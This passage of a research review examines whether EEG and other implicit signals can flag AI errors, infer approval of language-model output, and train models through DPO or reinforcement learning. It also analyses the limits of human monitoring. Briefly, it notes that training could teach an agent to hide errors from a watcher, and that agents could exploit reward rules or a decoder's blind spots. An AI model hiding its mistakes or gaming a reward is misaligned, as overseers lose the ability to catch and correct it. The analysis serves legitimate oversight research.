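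Proverbio and Dosaikina (2026), in *Neural signatures of hyper-realistic AI-generated faces*, found larger effects in the averaged EEG of 26 people who were watching for bluish faces. Partial eta squared, the share of the variation that the type of face accounts for once other factors are set aside, was 0.29 for an early face-sensitive wave, 0.47 for the P300 and 0.45 for a later positive wave. These values show that the difference was consistent from person to person, but not whether a single viewing could be classified. The P300 averaged 5.55 microvolts for artificial faces and 4.91 for real ones.

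*Artificial faces*, the University of Milano-Bicocca's press release on the study, claims that the brain recognises such faces "even when conscious perception fails". But here too, the people who judged the faces, and identified only 33% of the artificial ones, were not the people whose brain signals were recorded. Another group, who did not know that any faces were artificial, rated the artificial faces as more attractive than the real ones (3.12 against 2.31 on a five-point scale) and more familiar (2.70 against 2.24). The brain may have been responding to those qualities, which people could report, rather than detecting that the faces were artificial. Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026), in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, also found that people remember AI faces better than real ones, so memorability is another possible explanation for the response.

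### Rapid pictures and forgotten failures

Experiments on rapid streams of pictures use people's own answers to compare what each person noticed with what that person missed. When two targets appear close together in a stream, people often miss the second. This is called the attentional blink. In *The N400 component reflecting semantic and repetition priming of visual scenes*, Guida, Kim and colleagues (2024) showed 20 people a picture, such as a doghouse in a yard, followed by a stream of ten pictures per second. The second target in the stream was either related to the first picture (a dog in a kitchen) or unrelated (a coffee mug on a table), and people had to say which it was. The N400 effect is the difference between the brain responses to unrelated and related pictures.

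The effect was large, at 1.39 standard deviations, when the second target came after the blink and people judged it correctly. During the blink, it was 0.48 to 0.71 for correct answers, depending on the time window, and 0.07 to 0.16 for wrong answers and guesses. For wrong answers and guesses, a Bayesian test favoured no effect by odds of between 3 and 4 to 1, which is moderate evidence that the brain did not compare the meanings of pictures that people failed to identify.

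Studies with words in the 1990s had found the opposite. As Guida and colleagues recount, the blink made people much worse at reporting whether a word was related to an earlier one, yet the N400 stayed the same size. This is still the strongest evidence that the brain can process meaning without awareness, although other reports of unconscious priming have not always replicated. Missed targets can also leave simpler traces. In *Exploring the role of expectations and stimulus relevance on stimulus-specific neural representations*, a decoder could distinguish missed Ds from missed Ks using EEG (p = 0.042). In *Detection of Near-Threshold Sounds is Independent of EEG Phase*, sounds that people failed to hear produced a negative wave of about 1 microvolt, compared with 4 for sounds they heard, and no later positive wave. In these studies the brain registered a letter or a sound, but to register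 an error, it would also have to compare what it took in with what should have been there.

Sentences that mislead people in the same way as the Moses question test this more directly. *Anomalies at the Borderline of Awareness* (Sanford, Leuthold and colleagues, 2011) used questions such as where to bury the survivors of an air crash. When people missed the anomaly, their EEG showed no evidence that they had detected it unconsciously. Even when people caught these well-hidden anomalies, there was no N400 effect. This matters for AI output because its false statements tend to suit their context. A thesis on the same subject, *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies*, reports some signs of unconscious processing in eye movements or EEG, but describes them as weak and in need of replication.

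The clearest gap between brain signals and reports comes from errors that people noticed and then forgot. In *EEG and Eye Tracking Signatures of Target Encoding during Structured Visual Search* (Brouwer, Hogervorst and colleagues, 2017), 21 people monitored 15 simulated systems. Each system showed for one second whether it was working or had failed, and at the end of the round people clicked on the ones that had failed. They reported 96% of the failures when this was their only task, and 73% when they also did sums in their heads. The failures they left out had produced much the same P300 as those they reported, and a decoder could barely tell the two apart, with 52% accuracy. Brouwer and colleagues contrast this with *EEG precursors of detected and missed targets during free-viewing search* (Dias, Sajda and colleagues, 2013), in which people looked straight at a target without recognising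 it, and the average response resembled that to any other object.

People's own slips are the other possible exception. Researchers long believed that the error-related negativity, the early brain wave after a wrong key press, appeared even when people did not notice the slip, and that only a later positive wave depended on awareness. *Error awareness and the insula* describes later experiments in which the early wave also varied with awareness, while *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* lists several studies that found no such link. Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025) found that people can also notice a slip without producing the early wave (*Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*). Even if the brain registers some of a person's own unnoticed slips, it may not register an agent's unnoticed mistakes, because the watcher may not know what the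 agent should have done.

### The ceiling, and what a button would catch

If missed errors leave no trace, the watcher's attention limits what any decoder can achieve. Let n be the share of actual errors that the watcher notices, s the share of noticed errors that set off the decoder, and f the share of everything else that does. The share of errors that the decoder catches is

caught = n × s + (1 − n) × f

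If the watcher notices 30% of errors, and the decoder fires on 85% of those and on 15% of everything else, the decoder catches 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 36% of all errors. This is more than the watcher noticed, but only because 10.5 of the 36 percentage points come from false alarms that happen to coincide with missed errors. A perfect decoder of perceived errors, which fired on every error the watcher noticed and on nothing else, would catch exactly 30%.

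The AUC has a similar limit. A perfect decoder would rank the noticed 30% of errors above every correct action but would do no better than chance on the other 70%, so its AUC for actual errors would be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. A better recording cap or a larger training set cannot raise this limit, and it would fall if training taught the agent to hide its errors.

A button has the same limit, since people can only press it for errors they notice. The table compares the button with brain signals over 10,000 actions, 100 of them errors, on the assumption that the watcher presses for every error they notice and never by mistake.

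| | Errors caught, of 100 | Correct actions flagged, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Button alone | 30 | 0 |
| Decoder alone | 36 | 1,485 |
| Button and decoder | 40.5 | 1,485 |
| Button, plus a random check of 15% of the other actions | 40.5 | 1,485 |

The last two rows are identical, so once the watcher reports everything they notice, the decoder adds no more than random spot checks, which need no headset. Real watchers also press by mistake and object to actions that are fine, but a decoder would pick up many of those mistaken objections too.

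In the hallucination study, Zhu and colleagues report that EEG detected false content with an AUC of 0.93, ahead of four automatic methods that scored between 0.85 and 0.89, such as measuring the model's uncertainty or asking it again. But the EEG score came from the averaged responses of 27 people who had studied each photograph and been told to look for mistakes. The natural comparison is a vote among the same 27 people, using the yes-or-no answers they had already given by pressing a key at the end of each sentence. EEG could add the location of the error, because a "no" does not identify the false word.

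Brain signals can contribute more when people notice errors without reporting them. If the watcher in the example pressed the button for only half of the errors they noticed, the button would catch 15 of the 100, and the decoder would pick up about 13 of the 15 they noticed but did not report. This may happen when agents move too fast for people to press in time, or when people have a second task, as in the monitoring experiment. Even in these cases, the decoder would need to be much better than current ones. When participants in that experiment did mental arithmetic as well, the decoder told failures from working systems with 59% accuracy. If it was equally accurate on both, it would recover about one forgotten failure every two rounds and wrongly flag about ten working systems in the same time.

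A graded brain signal might also reveal doubts too weak to make someone press a button, if Steinhauser and Yeung are right about how awareness of an error develops. But a supervisor can find out about those doubts more easily by asking people to press whenever they are unsure or to move a slider.

Both methods can catch more errors when people notice more of them. When researchers moved Moses to the start of the sentence and asked whether the statement was true or false, people fell for the illusion in 26.5% of their answers, down from 52.3%. The thesis on semantic anomalies also found that detection depends on mental load and on the instructions people receive.

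Brain recordings may also show when the watcher has stopped paying attention, which a button cannot do. In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, researchers recorded the magnetic fields of people's brains during a monitoring task and used differences in that activity to predict misses before they happened. A supervisor could use such a warning to have someone recheck the agent's actions from that period, even if the watcher's brain had not registered any particular mistake.

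## Reading approval of language-model output from EEG

Users of language models rarely press feedback buttons. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which only 1–3% of users gave a thumbs up or down. If EEG could show whether a reader approves of an answer, developers could get feedback on every answer that someone reads while wearing an EEG cap.

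EEG is worth recording only if it adds information that developers could not get more easily. A program can often predict from an answer's text whether people will like it, so a decoder that receives both the text and the EEG may get all its accuracy from the text. Researchers therefore have to compare it with a decoder that receives only the text. Clicks and mouse movements are also easy to collect, since any website can record them.

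### Preference pairs from film reviews

In *Cognitive Feedback*, Harada and Oseki (2025) ran what they believe is the first experiment to train a language model on preferences inferred from EEG. They used existing recordings of 12 people who had read about 400 sentences from film reviews, one at a time, and judged whether each was positive, neutral or negative. The correct labels came from a standard collection of reviews and were positive for 140 sentences, neutral for 137 and negative for 123. For each word, 840 numbers describe the reader's EEG while their eyes rested on it.

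Harada and Oseki paired each positive sentence with neutral or negative ones and treated the positive sentence as the preferred one. They then trained a decoder, built from the language model Llama-3-8B, to score each sentence based on its text and the EEG. They used the same training rule as reward models, which teaches the decoder to score the preferred sentence in each pair above the other. To test the decoder, they held out a tenth of the sentences at a time and had it rank the new pairs, 3,640 in total.

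The last step is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on such pairs without a separate reward model. It starts from two copies of the model, here GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019. One copy stays fixed while the other learns. For a pair in which text A beat text B, let r(A) be the probability that the learning copy gives to A divided by the probability that the fixed copy gives to it, and let r(B) be the same ratio for B. Training increases

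P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [log r(A) − log r(B)]))

where β is a constant that controls how far the learning copy moves away from the fixed one. At the start the copies are identical, so both ratios are 1 and P is 0.5. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, then with β at 0.5, P rises to 0.67. GPT-2 never receives any brain data. The EEG can affect it only by changing which text in a pair counts as the winner.

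### What the EEG added to the text

Harada and Oseki tested two versions of the decoder, with and without EEG, and also replaced the EEG with random numbers. The table shows the share of new pairs that each decoder ordered correctly, where guessing would score 50%.

| Decoder's input | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 79.3% | 79.1% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% | 81.6% |
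| Text and random numbers | 75.4% | 77.4% |

Most of the accuracy comes from the text. In the first version, text alone gave an accuracy 29 percentage points above guessing. Adding EEG raised accuracy by another 3.6 points, which removed about one in six of the remaining errors.

The random numbers are a useful check because a decoder that contains a language model can score well without using the EEG. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024) examined systems meant to turn EEG into sentences and found that they scored about the same with real EEG as with random input. The systems had been tested with the correct previous word supplied at every step, which at least tripled their scores. Without that help, their output often began with "He was", whatever the person had read. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) takes this as a sign that many of the decoded words come from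 the language model's own predictions.

Harada and Oseki's decoder passes this check, since real EEG improved its results and random numbers worsened them. But random numbers are a weak comparison because they lack the regularities of real EEG, so they may confuse the decoder more than irrelevant EEG would. A stricter test would pair each sentence with EEG recorded while the same reader read a different sentence. Another would replace the EEG with eye-tracking data, which the original recordings also contain. The EEG features cover the time the reader looked at each word, so they may reflect eye movements as well as brain activity.

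Even if the 3.6-point gain comes from brain activity, training on more text might have produced it too. The decoder learned the task from about 360 sentences at a time, and labelled film reviews are plentiful.

### Comparable to human feedback

The abstract of *Cognitive Feedback* reports performance "comparable to explicit human feedback". Harada and Oseki had human ratings for only 47 of the sentences, which gave 506 pairs for this comparison. They trained three copies of GPT-2, one on the order from the human ratings, one on the order from the EEG decoder, and one on the order from the text-only decoder. GPT-4o then judged which model wrote the more positive film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored the reviews separately. The model trained with EEG did better than GPT-2 without this training, and about as well as the other two trained models or slightly better.

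That result was likely regardless of what the EEG contributed, because the three sets of training data must have been very similar. If the decoders were as accurate on these 506 pairs as on the full set, the text-only decoder put about 105 of them in the wrong order and the EEG decoder about 87, so the EEG corrected a net 18 or so. All three models were learning to write positive reviews from data in which roughly four in five pairs or more favored the positive review, and the untrained model already wrote positive reviews more than 70% of the time when given the training prompt.

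The labels also did not measure the readers' preferences. Nobody asked the 12 readers which sentences they liked, and a reader may well enjoy a witty attack on a bad film more than dull praise for a good one. Each sentence had the same label for every reader, so the decoder could not learn individual taste.

The evaluation also measured positivity, which is a poor proxy for approval. One test prompt began "Do we really need a 77-minute film to tell us". The trained model completed the question, answered "Absolutely!" and praised the players of a "great team". The classifier labeled this positive, although a person asking for a film review would hardly approve of it.

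The experiment shows that EEG-based labels can be used through the whole training process and change a model's output. It does not yet show that they save human effort, because the decoder needed labelled sentences to learn from. To save effort, a decoder would have to learn from a small labelled set and then work on a much larger unlabelled one.

### Agreement and disagreement

Gherman and Zander (2025), in *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, tested more directly whether EEG reveals a reader's approval. They used questionnaires to select students with egalitarian views on immigration, racism, gender equality and LGBTQ rights. The students watched short news clips on these subjects. After each clip, they read ten comments, one word at a time. Only the last word of each comment determined whether it fitted their views. The students then pressed a button to agree, disagree or say they were uncertain.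 In a separate task, they judged simple statements of fact, such as "A baby cat is called a puppy".

The researchers fitted a separate decoder for each of 13 people, using 80% of that person's trials, and tested it on the rest. Guessing would score about 50%.

| What the decoder had to tell apart | Accuracy in calibration | Accuracy on held-out trials |
|---|---|---|
| Morally charged and neutral words | 78% | 76% |
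| Comments the reader agreed and disagreed with | 49% | 52% |
| True and false statements of fact | 66% | 62% |

Only the middle row is relevant to approval, and the decoder failed there under favourable conditions. The readers had clear views and knew when the decisive word was coming, and the researchers had removed the roughly 10% of trials in which a reader's answer did not match the expected one. With only 13 people, a weak signal remains possible, and given how much they varied, the true average could be as high as about 57%. But Gherman and Zander also cite a doctoral thesis in which the same distinction could not be reliably decoded from two earlier datasets.

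The 76% result for morally charged words is weaker than it looks. These words always came last in the sentence, after a cross on the screen, and stayed visible for a second and a half. The neutral words came from the middle of sentences and disappeared sooner. A decoder could separate the two groups by detecting the end of a sentence, and Gherman and Zander acknowledge the difference in position. If the signal does reflect moral content, it could show a developer that a topic is sensitive, but not which side the reader takes.

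The 62% accuracy for facts is reliably above guessing across the group but still far too low to correct a chatbot. A language model can also check facts like whether a baby cat is called a puppy without EEG. EEG would be more useful for statements that readers can check but a program cannot, such as claims about the reader's own life or work.

In their spoken-dialogue study, Mihić Zidar and colleagues calibrated the decoder on a different task, cursor jumps, as in the original Berlin experiment. They then ran it while two people talked with an AI agent. The agent showed ten pictures of scenes and spoke six sentences about each. Some sentences ended as expected, such as one about onions going into the soup. Others ended oddly, such as one in which someone eating soup could taste the mould. After each sentence, the participants said how unexpected the last word was and which word they had expected.

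The decoder showed no clear response to the final words. Its output rose and fell throughout, as it had on the cursor task, so the researchers did not run a statistical test. They suggest a possible explanation, which is that a word can fit a sentence in many ways and to many degrees, whereas a cursor moves either towards or away from its target. They also think a decoder used during conversation may need help finding the moments that matter.

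The pilot is therefore weak evidence against the idea. The researchers knew when each word began, so they could have scored only the half second after each final word, as the decoder had learned to do with jumps. Even a clear response could have reflected surprise at the mouldy soup rather than disapproval of the agent.

A second decoder, for mental workload, did somewhat better. Two other people tried to spell increasingly difficult words for an AI agent. Their decoded workload rose over the ten rounds, though reliably for only one of them. Because the words got harder over time, tiredness or drift in the recording could have produced the same rise.

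### Revising an image until the viewer is satisfied

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used EEG to predict whether people were satisfied with AI-generated images. Ten people each viewed 130 images. For each one, they saw a written prompt for five seconds, then the prompt and image together for three, and then pressed a button for satisfied or unsatisfied. The best decoder, a network pretrained on a large collection of EEG, predicted their answers with 80.7% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers note that performance is still limited without calibration to the individual.

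Each viewer rated every image twice in a row, and the researchers discarded the trial if the two answers differed. They also kept at most 50 satisfied and 50 unsatisfied trials per person, so they left out at least 30 of each person's 130 trials. The paper does not state how many of these were inconsistent. Discarding the inconsistent trials makes the decoder look better than it would be in use, because people presumably change their answer most often when they are undecided. If viewers were undecided about one image in five, and the decoder could only guess on those, its accuracy over all images would be 0.8 × 80.7% + 0.2 × 50% = 75%.

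The EEG could reflect the button press rather than the viewer's judgment, but Zhang and colleagues handled this problem fairly well. They used only the two seconds of EEG that ended 0.3 seconds before the press. Accuracy was highest one to two seconds before the press, and removing the electrodes over the brain's movement areas lowered it the least. Removing the frontal electrodes lowered it the most, to 75.9%. However, frontal electrodes also pick up eye movements, and the paper describes no preprocessing step to remove that signal. A viewer searching an image for a missing object is likely to move their eyes differently from one who has found everything.

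The study also lacks the comparison that Harada and Oseki made for text. Zhang and colleagues had a program that estimated how well each image matched its prompt, but they did not report how well it predicted the viewers' ratings. If it predicted them with 80% accuracy, the EEG might add little.

The researchers then built the decoder into a loop. When it detected dissatisfaction, a second AI model criticised the image and rewrote the prompt, and the generator produced another image, up to five times. The EEG determined only whether the loop continued and gave the second model no information about what was wrong. Five people judged the results, and the success rate is the share of images they explicitly rated as satisfactory.

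The success rate rose for all seven image generators. But the only control condition was the first image, before any revision, so the improvement could have come from the rewriting, the EEG or both. To help separate the two, the third column of figures shows how often the loop would end with a satisfactory image if rewriting did nothing. The calculation assumes that each new image had the same chance of success as the first, and that the decoder was right 80.7% of the time about both good and bad images. The last column shows the result if the decoder were replaced by a viewer who presses a button and makes no mistakes.

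| Generator | First image (reported) | After the loop (reported) | New images and decoder (calculated) | New images and button (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3% | 28% | 10% | 18% |
| Wanx-v1 | 7% | 18% | 19% | 34% |
| Wan2.2-t2i-flash | 33% | 65% | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen-image-plus | 39% | 80% | 71% | 95% |
| Doubao-seedream-3-0 | 55% | 92% | 83% | over 99% |
| Doubao-seedream-4-0 | 58% | 95% | 85% | over 99% |
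| GPT-4o Image | 65% | 92% | 88% | over 99% |

For most generators, retrying until the decoder detected satisfaction would be enough to explain most of the gain. In that case, the EEG helped by determining when to stop. For Stable Diffusion XL, however, most of the gain must have come from better prompts. The calculation probably overstates the decoder's contribution, because a generator that cannot count will fail repeatedly on the same prompt. Fresh attempts would therefore help less than calculated, and rewriting the prompt must have helped more.

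Zhang and colleagues found that scores kept rising over five rounds of revision, and interpret this as evidence that the EEG provides consistent guidance. Five rounds of revision without EEG might produce the same rise. The study lacks simple controls, such as revising every image five times, stopping at random after the same average number of rounds, or letting the second AI model decide when to stop. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the paper's supplement reports a 70–75% success rate for the strongest generators alone, higher than the 55–65% in the main results.

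A button would outperform the decoder in every row of the table, but the intended users are people with severe motor impairments who may be unable to press one. For them, an imperfect yes or no could be valuable. None of the ten participants had such an impairment, and the decoder was trained on EEG segments selected by counting back from a button press. A version for these users would have to detect when the person had made a judgment without relying on a button press.

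### Clicks and mouse movements

The best test of whether EEG adds information beyond ordinary behaviour, such as clicks, comes from web search. In *Relevance Feedback with Brain Signals*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2023) recorded 21 people as they searched for information and rated how relevant the results were. They then reordered the results using up to three sources: a language model's comparison of the query with each page, the person's clicks, and a relevance score decoded from EEG. They trained each person's decoder on other people's data until that person had provided 100 examples, and after that only on the person's earlier searches, so the training data never included the search being tested.

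The decoder's AUC was about 0.70. Adding EEG to the text and clicks improved the ranking's NDCG@10 by 8.8% for results the person had not yet seen and by 7.4% for those already seen. NDCG@10 is higher when the most relevant pages are nearer the top of the first ten results. EEG helped most when clicks were missing or misleading, for example when a promising headline led to a disappointing page.

This is good evidence that even a mediocre decoder can add useful information to content and clicks. The baseline did not include the time people spent on each page, which is easy to record and can also show that a page disappointed the person who clicked on it. Relevance is a narrower judgement than approval. Someone looking for the price of a Persian cat can recognise a relevant page without having an opinion on how well it is written.

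Chang and colleagues used signals that are cheap to record to study people's reactions to answers from language models. Online workers asked questions about subjects of their choice, read two answers side by side and said which they preferred. A website recorded their mouse movements and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. Programs given only the text predicted these preferences with about 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Text was a much weaker predictor here than in the film-review study because both answers came from capable models and the labels were the readers' own preferences.

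Adding mouse and gaze data raised accuracy to 64%. Some of that increase may be an artefact, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the test examples. With every feature included, accuracy was 61%. Most of the benefit came from the mouse data, partly because people have to scroll to read a long answer and tend to read further when they like it.

The group then used DPO to train eight small language models on the predicted preferences, and another AI model graded their answers from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from the text alone raised the average grade by 0.12, and training on predictions that used the mouse data but not the gaze data raised it by 0.35. Training on people's stated preferences raised it by only 0.11. Chang and colleagues attribute the difference between the last two results to the training method, which gave more weight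 to confident predictions. It could not do this for stated preferences because they came without a confidence level.

In the same figures, predictions that were right only 55% of the time improved the models as much as people's own choices did, so matching the gains from human feedback can be weak evidence that a signal reflects people's preferences. Harada and Oseki's comparison has the same weakness, so the decoder's accuracy is better evidence about EEG than the quality of the resulting model. Chang and colleagues' task would be a good test of that accuracy because the text alone reveals little about what a reader will choose. Recording EEG during the task would also show whether it predicts a reader's choice any better than mouse movements do.

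## Training an agent on a decoded brain signal

The film-review experiment used EEG only to rank pairs of texts. An agent that learns by trial and error takes thousands of actions, and a decoder can label each one as right or wrong from the brain signals of someone watching. How much these labels help the agent depends on how often they are wrong and where they enter the learning procedure.

### Reward, value and replay

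Most researchers add the signal to the reward. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, trained a simulated robot arm with the rule

total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

where p is the decoder's probability that the watcher perceived an error and α sets how much the signal counts. With α at 0.3, an action with p = 0.9 costs the agent 0.12, and one with p = 0.2 earns it 0.09. When the decoder has no idea, p is 0.5 and the reward stays as it was. Kim and Shin's previous study, *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used 1 − p instead, which is never negative. That can cause trouble if an attempt ends as soon as the agent succeeds, because the agent then collects more bonuses by dawdling. In that study every attempt lasted 1,000 steps, so dawdling should not have paid.

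The signal can also adjust the agent's estimate of an action's value. This estimate, Q, is like the estimate V for a whole state, but it applies to one action in that state. After each step the algorithm moves Q towards a target:

target = R + γ × Q(next state, best next action)

*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, the Tufts group's study of July 2026, has one formula for adjusting this target, the reward or a third quantity, the replay priority:

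n = (x + c × μ[ŷ]) × β

Here x is the number to adjust, ŷ is the decoder's label, c is its confidence in that label, μ[ŷ] is the average of x over actions with that label, and β is a scaling factor. Suppose x is a target value of 4, the average target is 5 for good actions and 1 for bad ones, the confidence is 0.7 and β is 1. The target becomes 4 + 0.7 × 5 = 7.5 if the decoder labels the action good, and 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 4.7 if it labels the action bad.

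Replay priority determines what the agent practises. Many agents store their experiences and learn from each one several times. In the simplest version of prioritised replay, the program picks experience i with probability

P(i) = priority of i / sum of all priorities

so with priorities of 1, 1 and 2, it picks the third experience half the time. The priority is normally the gap between what the agent expected and what happened, and the Tufts formula adjusts it with the decoder's label. A wrong label here wastes some practice, but it does not tell the agent that a bad action was good.

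### How many viewings a noisy decoder needs

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 when the decoder flags an error and 1 otherwise. With a perfect decoder, good actions receive 1 and bad ones 0. If the decoder instead flags 67% of bad actions and 33% of good ones, a good action receives 0.67 on average and a bad one 0.33, so the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.34.

The order is still right, but the agent needs several viewings to find it. After n viewings of each action, the standard error of the difference between their average rewards is

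√(2 × 0.67 × 0.33 / n) = 0.665 / √n

The gap of 0.34 equals two standard errors when n is (2 × 0.665 / 0.34)² = 15.3, or about 16 viewings of each action. The agent's averages then rank the two actions correctly about 98% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other decoders, assuming each is equally accurate on good and bad actions.

| Decoder accuracy | Reward gap | Viewings of each action |
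|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.10 | 198 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 48 |
| 67% | 0.34 | 16 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 11 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 4 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 2 |

A few points of accuracy matter a lot when a decoder is near 50%. A decoder that is 55% accurate needs four times as many viewings as one that is 60% accurate, and many decoders score in this range on people they were not trained on.

A ten-by-ten maze with four possible moves has up to 400 combinations of cell and move. At 16 viewings each and one move every 1.5 seconds, someone would have to watch for two hours and 40 minutes. A real agent can need less viewing, because a neural network applies what it learns in one cell to similar cells, and because many cells are far from the route. But the calculation assumes that the decoder's errors are independent. If a watcher daydreams for a minute, the decoder will probably miss most of the mistakes made then.

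### Errors that more data does not remove

The calculation also assumes that the decoder has one error rate for all good actions and one for all bad actions. Suppose a robot arm can carry a block past a glass by two routes. The wide route is safe but looks odd, so the decoder flags it 60% of the time and its average reward is 0.40. The short route sometimes knocks the glass over but usually looks fine, so the decoder flags it 30% of the time and its average reward is 0.70. After 16 viewings of each route, the agent has about a 96% chance of preferring the short one. After 1,000 viewings, it is practically certain to prefer it.

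More data therefore helps only if the decoder flags each bad action more often than the good action it competes with. In the maze experiment by Xu and colleagues, the decoder was right about 75% of the time for both wrong and right moves, averaged over watchers. Its accuracy varied from move to move, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points for wrong moves and 7 for right ones. If its accuracy were two standard deviations below average, the decoder would still flag a wrong move 49% of the time, and it would mistakenly flag a right move 39% of the time. So in the maze, the decoder would mostly still flag wrong moves more often than the right moves they compete with. But a maze is about the easiest case, since the watcher can see which way the agent should go.

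Training makes the problem worse because the agent searches for actions that earn a high reward, so it tends to keep the bad actions that the decoder rarely flags. The decoder's accuracy on random mistakes therefore overestimates its accuracy on the mistakes a trained agent still makes.

One way to limit the effect of the watcher's misconceptions is to keep a reliable task reward and use the brain signal only early in training. The agent may learn the misconceptions at first, but the task reward can correct them later. This works only where somebody can write down a reliable task reward, which rules out many of the tasks for which people most want human feedback.

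### Short sessions with a watcher

Xu and colleagues began with a simple method that reduced the agent's reward whenever the decoder detected an error. This method required a label for every move, or about 2,070 labels per training run, which is equivalent to 52 minutes of watching. Each person's session with a game lasted less than 15 minutes, and the learning curves average ten runs, so the researchers must have reused recorded reactions for most of these labels.

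Their main method needs a person only before training starts. A search program generates 20 attempts at the maze, mixing sensible moves with exploratory ones, and the decoder labels every move from the watcher's EEG. The researchers then fit a score H to each move in each cell, as if the watcher would choose moves with probability

P(move) = exp(H(move) / τ) / sum of exp(H / τ) over all moves in that cell

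where τ controls how strongly the choice favours the best score. Fitting raises the probability of moves that the decoder accepted and lowers the probability of moves that it flagged. With scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 and τ at 1, the four probabilities are 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. A low score makes a move unlikely without ruling it out, which limits the damage from a few wrong labels.

The last step turns the scores into a bonus for each move:

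bonus = H(cell, move) − γ × (best H in the next cell)

Another term, which depends only on the cell, smooths the scores where labels are missing. The agent receives the game's own reward plus the bonus multiplied by 3e^(−k/80), where k is the number of games it has played. This weight falls from 3 at the start to 1.1 after 80 games and 0.15 after 240, by which point the agent is learning almost entirely from whether it wins.

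Xu and colleagues report that training was 2.25 times as fast with brain signals as without them. Their method used 506 labels on average, 76% fewer than the simple method, which also uses EEG. A person would have to watch for less than 13 minutes to provide these labels, whereas an agent trained without a watcher needs none.

The gain in speed is real but of modest value, because it is measured in games played by the agent, and simulated maze games take almost no resources to run. A similar gain would be more useful on a physical robot. The experiment also did not include agents that learned from key presses on the same 20 attempts, a comparison that would have shown whether EEG was a good way to collect the labels.

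In *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals*, Akinola, Wang and colleagues (2019) left the brain signal out of the reward. Their simulated robot had to cross an 11 by 12 metre room without hitting anything. It could move 30 centimetres forward or turn 30° to either side. The reward was 100 for reaching the goal, −100 for a collision and −1 for any other step. With this reward alone, the robot hardly ever reached the goal by chance, so it had little to learn from.

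Seven people each watched random moves for 20 minutes to calibrate the decoder, and a five-minute test followed. Each person then watched the robot live for 25 minutes, while a small network learned from about 1,000 decoded labels which action the watcher would approve of in each position. The robot later trained on the task reward without the person. The network chose the robot's actions in 80% of attempts at the start of this training and in none from the halfway point. A wrong label could lead the robot to take bad actions, but it could not change the reward for a collision.

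The method worked for the five people whose decoders were 60% to 67% accurate, and failed for the other two, whose decoders were 56% and 57% accurate. The researchers had also trained the robot on simulated labels of known accuracy. When those labels were at least 60% accurate, the robot learned about as well as it did with a carefully designed reward that measured its distance and direction to the goal. The number of viewings needed rises steeply as accuracy falls from 60% to 55%, which is consistent with a cut-off just below 60%.

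The best route took 17 to 19 steps. If 1,000 labels are spread over 18 steps and three actions, each action gets about 18 viewings at each step, far fewer than the 48 that a 60% decoder needs. The network evidently only had to bring the robot to the goal often enough for the task reward to guide the rest of the training, which did not require ranking every action correctly.

This is the best evidence that EEG from someone watching live can help an agent learn, because the people were reacting to the robot being trained. But the goal never moved and the robot always started within the same 20-centimetre square, so it learned little more than one route. The researchers also labelled the calibration data using a program that calculated the best action at every step, and such a program could have steered the robot by itself. Akinola and colleagues point out that calibration can use a simpler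 task, such as one in a smaller room. The method would then be useful for tasks that no program can solve yet.

### Recorded reactions to a different robot

In the two more ambitious studies, by Kim and Shin, a simulated arm has to pick up an object and carry it past obstacles to a goal. In the first study, from July 2025, the arm's success rate late in training was 0.39 with EEG feedback. It was 0.00 with a sparse reward, which covered only success and collisions, and 0.54 with a dense reward, which also measured how closely the arm followed an ideal path. The second study, from November 2025, compared several weights for the brain signal. The table gives its averages and the spread around each.

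| Weight α | Success rate | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| No brain signal | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.5 ± 9.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 3.0 ± 9.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.7 ± 15.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.4 ± 9.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.4 ± 15.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.9 ± 15.2 |

The agent's success rises from 0.22 to 0.37 when the decoder's labels have a weight of 0.3, and falls to 0.14 at 0.5. Kim and colleagues attribute the fall to amplified noise in the EEG, but a larger weight amplifies the decoder's correct labels as much as its wrong ones. The larger weight changes the balance between the labels and the task reward, so at a high weight the agent follows the labels even where they conflict with the task reward.

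The spreads are so wide that the best weight is uncertain. The paper does not give the number of runs behind each average. If it was five, as in the tests on individual people, the rise of 0.15 has a standard error of 0.26 and could easily be luck. With 60 independent runs per condition, the rise would be about two standard errors, but 0.3 was the best of five weights, and choosing the best of five makes a lucky result more likely. The best results in the July study came at a weight of 0.7, the highest tested. Kim and colleagues conclude that small to moderate weights reduced collisions, but their table shows more collisions at 0.1 and 0.2 than without the brain signal.

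A more serious problem is that the EEG came from Ehrlich and Cheng's dataset, whose participants watched a real robot, not the simulated arm. The researchers therefore had to choose which recording to use as feedback after each of the arm's actions.

The papers describe the timing of this procedure, but none of them gives a rule for matching a recording to what the arm had just done. Kim and colleagues write that the recordings were "streamed sequentially" through the decoder. The July paper and *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, the master's thesis on the same work, mention a buffer that preserved the timing of a live system.

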